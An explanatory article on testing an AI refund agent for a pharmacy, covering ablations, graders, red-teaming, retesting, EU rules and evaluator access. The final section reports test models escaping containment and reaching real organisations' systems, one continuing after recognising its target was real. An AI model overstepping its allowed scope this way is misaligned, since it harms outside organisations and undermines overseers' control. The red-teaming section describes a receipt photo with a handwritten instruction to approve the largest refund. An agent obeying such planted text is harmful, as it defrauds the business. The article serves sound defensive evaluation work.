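Testers upload the photos through the pharmacy's app on ordinary phones, because sending the files straight to the model's API would skip the app's compression and the resizer. Singapore AISI also advises testers to reproduce the tools, the filters and any memory of earlier conversations. With that memory, a customer who returned something last month may get a different answer from a new customer.

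The requests come from past customers who agreed to this use, and staff work out the correct refund for each from the original documents. The pharmacy uses 1,000 requests to find faults and keeps a separate 3,000 for the final test. The International Network also insists on separate sets, because a system will score misleadingly well on the items used to adjust it. Its rule of thumb is to use 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and 20% to 30% for the final test. The pharmacy needs a larger final set because wrong refunds are rare.

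For every request, the software saves what enters and leaves each stage: the original photo, the picture that the model receives, each tool call and its result, the draft reply, the filter's decision and the final reply. It also saves the payment record, which shows whether the agent paid a refund it promised. Suppose a receipt shows £18.40 and the agent refunds £13.40. The original photo is sharp, but in the resized one the 8 looks like a 3. Someone who saw only the original photo and the refund would blame the model and might pay for a better one, even though it would receive the same blurred picture.

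### Bare model, system and single changes

The bare model cannot pay refunds, so the pharmacy gives it a version of the task that it can do. It sends the model the original photo, the customer's message and the refund rules, and asks what refund is due. On the first 1,000 requests, the results are:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model right | 982 | 9 |
| Bare model wrong | 6 | 3 |

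The bare model was wrong 9 times and the agent 12 times. The difference of three understates the effect of the software around the model, which changed the outcome of 15 requests by introducing nine errors and correcting six. The saved records show that seven of the new errors occurred because the resizer blurred small print, and two because the database returned an older order. The six corrected errors were misread prices, which the software caught by checking them against the order. In the three errors that the model and the agent shared, the model swapped the day and the month.

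The team tests these explanations by changing one stage at a time and running the same requests again:

| Configuration | Wrong refunds in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Complete agent | 12 |
| Complete agent, second run | 13 |
| Original photo instead of the resized one | 5 |
| No check against the order | 18 |
| No output filter | 12 |

The second run gives a rough idea of how much the count varies by chance, though several repeats would be better. Removing the filter changes nothing because the filter reads the reply, which comes after the money has been sent. To stop wrong payments, the pharmacy needs a check that runs before the payment tool. Changing one setting at a time can miss faults that occur only when two particular settings are combined, so a company with many configurations should also test a set that covers every pair of settings.

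The pharmacy now sends photos at full size and states the date format in the system prompt.

### Changes that should make no difference

The pharmacy submits 500 requests twice, unchanged, and the agent's decision differs in five. These five are the baseline, since random sampling and server load can change a decision on their own. The pharmacy then adds one row of pixels to each photo, and six decisions differ from the first run. When it changes the customer's first name instead, 19 differ. A name should not affect a refund, so the team looks for bias in the model and for faults in how the scaffold searches for orders. The team should decide in advance how large an excess over the baseline would matter, as in an equivalence test.

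This test takes little work because it needs no answer key, but an agent that refused everyone would pass it. So the pharmacy also makes changes that should affect the refund, such as a different price on the receipt. If the refund stays the same, the agent may be ignoring the photo, or the software may have removed the change before the photo reached the model.

In a comment on NIST's draft guidance for benchmarks, researchers at Princeton University argued that evaluators should make reliability a separate objective from accuracy. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often a trivial change alters the result.

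### Checking the grader

A program can grade the payments by comparing the amount, order and recipient with the staff's answer. The agent's messages need a judge model to check for false promises and other customers' data. Staff label a sample of the messages, including ones the judge passed, to measure how often the judge misses failures and how often it raises false alarms. These labels can then be used to calibrate the score, but they limit how accurate the calibration can be.

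People may not agree on the labels either. In NIST's ARIA pilot, people annotated conversations with AI applications. The tables in NIST (2025) include 741 answers on whether an application had broken its rules, of which 111 were "unable to determine". If the pharmacy's staff are often unsure, the pharmacy should clarify the rule before concluding that the judge model is wrong.

Singapore AISI warns that scoring the exact order of tool calls suits a fixed workflow but can mislead for an open-ended agent, which may reach the right result by another path. The refund agent must look up an order before it pays, so the grader can require that one sequence. For the remaining steps, the grader should check the final state of the database.

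### Attackers and ordinary users

A low error rate with ordinary customers is weak evidence that the agent can resist fraud. A fraudster can send a photo containing a handwritten instruction to approve the largest refund, and can keep trying. The pharmacy needs testers who attack the agent and adapt to its answers. The attack success rate means little because it depends on which attacks the testers try, so the report should give the number of testers, the hours they spent and every kind of attack that worked.

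The ARIA pilot combined such attacks with other tests. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to NIST's summary. In NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), "model testing" is meant to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to put an application under stress, and field testing to examine regular use. Despite its name, model testing in ARIA means sending fixed prompts to a complete application, not to the bare model.

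Here are example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk:

| Test | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Attackers | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Testing with fixed prompts found the least risk for the first two applications but the most for the meal planner. Each application's overall score equals the highest of its three results. These results are only illustrative, because the fixed tests had five, three and eight prompts, and NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful. They are still a reason to use more than one kind of test.

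### When to test again

A faulty update can follow a clean test, as it did with Grok, so the pharmacy decides in advance which changes require which tests:

| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| System prompt, resizer, filter or app | 300 recent requests, all requests that failed before, and checks for failures that are never acceptable |
| Model, host or a new tool | full evaluation |
| Higher refund limit, new country or new kind of customer | new claim and limits, then a full evaluation |
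| Grader | new grader on the stored records, without running the agent |
| No known change | 300 recent requests every week |

The weekly run is meant to catch changes that a supplier makes without notice. Raising the refund limit changes only one number in the software, but each mistake can then cost more, so the old failure limit may be too high.

A short test needs its own threshold. Suppose the agent normally pays a wrong refund on 0.2% of requests, and the pharmacy starts a full evaluation whenever a short test of 300 requests produces two or more wrong refunds. If the error rate hasn't changed, about 12% of short tests will trigger an unnecessary full evaluation. If a change to the system raises the rate to 2%, the short test will detect it 98% of the time. It will usually miss a rise to 0.5%, which can be detected only in the accumulated weekly results.

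An example safety framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sets trigger points for lighter and full evaluations during development and deployment.

### The report

After the repairs, the agent pays six wrong refunds in the 3,000 final requests, well within the 20 that the pharmacy allowed. The rate is 0.2%, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.4%. The agent refuses 81 of 2,700 valid requests, or 3%. It never reveals another customer's order, which rules out a leak rate above roughly one in 1,000 but not a lower one.

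The published report should present these results with the claim, the limits and the list of stages. It should also state where the requests came from, how the grader performed, how many runs crashed, how the team counted those runs, and where the team departed from its plan. It should include the bare model's result under a separate label so that readers don't mistake it for the agent's.

The International Network advises evaluators to keep the full logs, including the judge model's, along with the code version and all settings. It also recommends version numbers for the evaluation itself, so that readers can tell a redesigned test from one with a small bug fix. For example, if the pharmacy replaced its 3,000 requests with harder ones, a higher failure rate would not mean that the agent had got worse.

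### Current guidance

Published guidance covers parts of this procedure. Singapore AISI's post of 8 July 2026 comes closest because it is about complete systems. It recommends testing individual components when a system underperforms, and monitoring the system after release. It does not recommend running the same test items on the bare model, so a company that follows it may not learn which faults come from its supplier's model.

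The best-practice document that the International Network published the same month is more exact about data, settings and logs, but it covers automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which together cover most of what could go wrong with the refund agent. It says that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers elsewhere for the rest.

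NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary document on automated benchmarks, covers agents. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and the International Network's July document still cites the draft. Another NIST draft, AI 200-2, describes TEVV-Athlon, a framework for testing and evaluation, and was open for comment until 6 October.

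The latest of these documents, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026), recommends how to design, run and report evaluations. It treats a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing with a given input. That includes harmless requests that carry a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the dose of a drug. This definition is too narrow for the refund agent, because the payment software can send the money to the wrong person even when the model requests the correct refund. Anthropic also explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built.

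### Models and systems under EU law

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to model providers and system providers. A pharmacy that rents a model and builds a refund agent with it is a system provider. The model's developer must comply with the rules for general-purpose models, and can follow the EU's code of practice to do so.

The code is voluntary. Developers may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

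The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Under the chapter, evaluation is part of a model's whole lifecycle, and developers should keep checking whether their safeguards work. According to the International Network, the chapter's third appendix requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects what the model did, not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test), and reproducibility.

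The appendix still covers part of the system. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires developers to bring out a model's abilities with methods that match both the people who might misuse the model and the context in which developers expect others to use it. Examples of these methods include scaffolds, tools and further training. If people mainly use a model in agents, a developer who tested it only through direct calls would have trouble meeting this requirement.

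The developer still does not have to test the pharmacy's agent, which it may never have heard of. The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* (2025), another part of the code, recognises that companies building on a model need to understand it well to integrate it and to meet their own duties under the Act. If a company changes a model enough to become the provider of the modified version, its commitments under that chapter cover only the modification. The pharmacy can therefore get information about the model through the code, but it has to test the combination itself.

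The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show either that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. Comparable benchmark scores are part of the evidence for similar safety, but two models with similar scores can behave quite differently inside the same scaffold.

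### Access, confidentiality and cost

To test the refund agent by changing one stage at a time, an outside evaluator needs the system prompt, the saved records and a way to switch stages off, which a customer account doesn't provide. The pharmacy can provide these for its own software, but the company hosting the model controls the rest.

Access to the developers themselves is improving. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced similar access for a team from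 METR, which will publish its results.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to confirm or refute the developer's specific safety claims. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but a large contract can still influence them.

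Some information has to stay private. Anthropic withholds details that could help malicious users or that are commercially sensitive, and relies on evaluators to publish their conclusions instead. The pharmacy's records contain names and medicines, so it should remove identities before anyone outside sees the records. If it also wants to keep its system prompt secret, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt. An auditor who later receives the prompt can then confirm that it is the one the pharmacy tested.

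Most of the cost comes from producing the answer key. If staff need two minutes to work out each correct refund, 4,000 requests take 133 hours. The tests described above need about 11,000 runs of the agent or model, which would cost £1,100 at 10p each. Once the answer key exists, testing another configuration costs little, so a company that has paid for the first evaluation has no good financial reason to skip testing the single-stage changes. For a team that cannot afford the full set, Singapore AISI recommends starting with a small, focused sample to find early problems.

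Even well-run evaluations may be hard to compare. An electronics shop's agent with a wrong-refund rate of 0.5% may be better than the pharmacy's agent if the shop's receipts are harder to read. Singapore AISI wants shared reporting standards for this reason. Common tests help only with what they cover. According to PYMNTS, NIST warned against reading too much into early results from its new evaluation programme, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. A company can use a common test to compare its system with others and its own requests to decide whether to release it, as long as it reports the two sets of results separately.

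### Realistic tests that stay contained

A realistic test gives an agent working tools, which it can use to do damage outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

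The cause was a fault in the test setup. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a partner's test environment was connected to the internet, and neither company knew. Claude mostly assumed the real systems it found were part of the exercise. An older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show a trend.

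The problem occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so an average score would never have revealed it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed it. Anthropic concludes that testers should check every route to the internet before a test, watch the logs during it and state clearly which systems are in scope. METR is investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks of access to transcripts from outside the period concerned and to employees, who may share confidential information.

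These models ran without the filters used in the released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models themselves could do. Anthropic says those filters would have blocked the behaviour. Removing a product's safeguards to test its model therefore also removes a protection for people outside the test, so the test environment has to provide that protection instead.

The pharmacy can copy its order database, fill it with invented customers and replace the payment service with a stand-in that answers in the same format but moves no money. Before each test, a script on the agent's machine tries to reach the real payment service and an outside website, and the test starts only if both attempts fail. The stand-in should sometimes respond late, return an error or not respond, as real services do. Otherwise, an agent that pays twice after a delayed confirmation could pass the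 test. To check that the stand-in behaves like the real service, staff can make a few small refunds to their own accounts through the real service and compare its records with the stand-in's.
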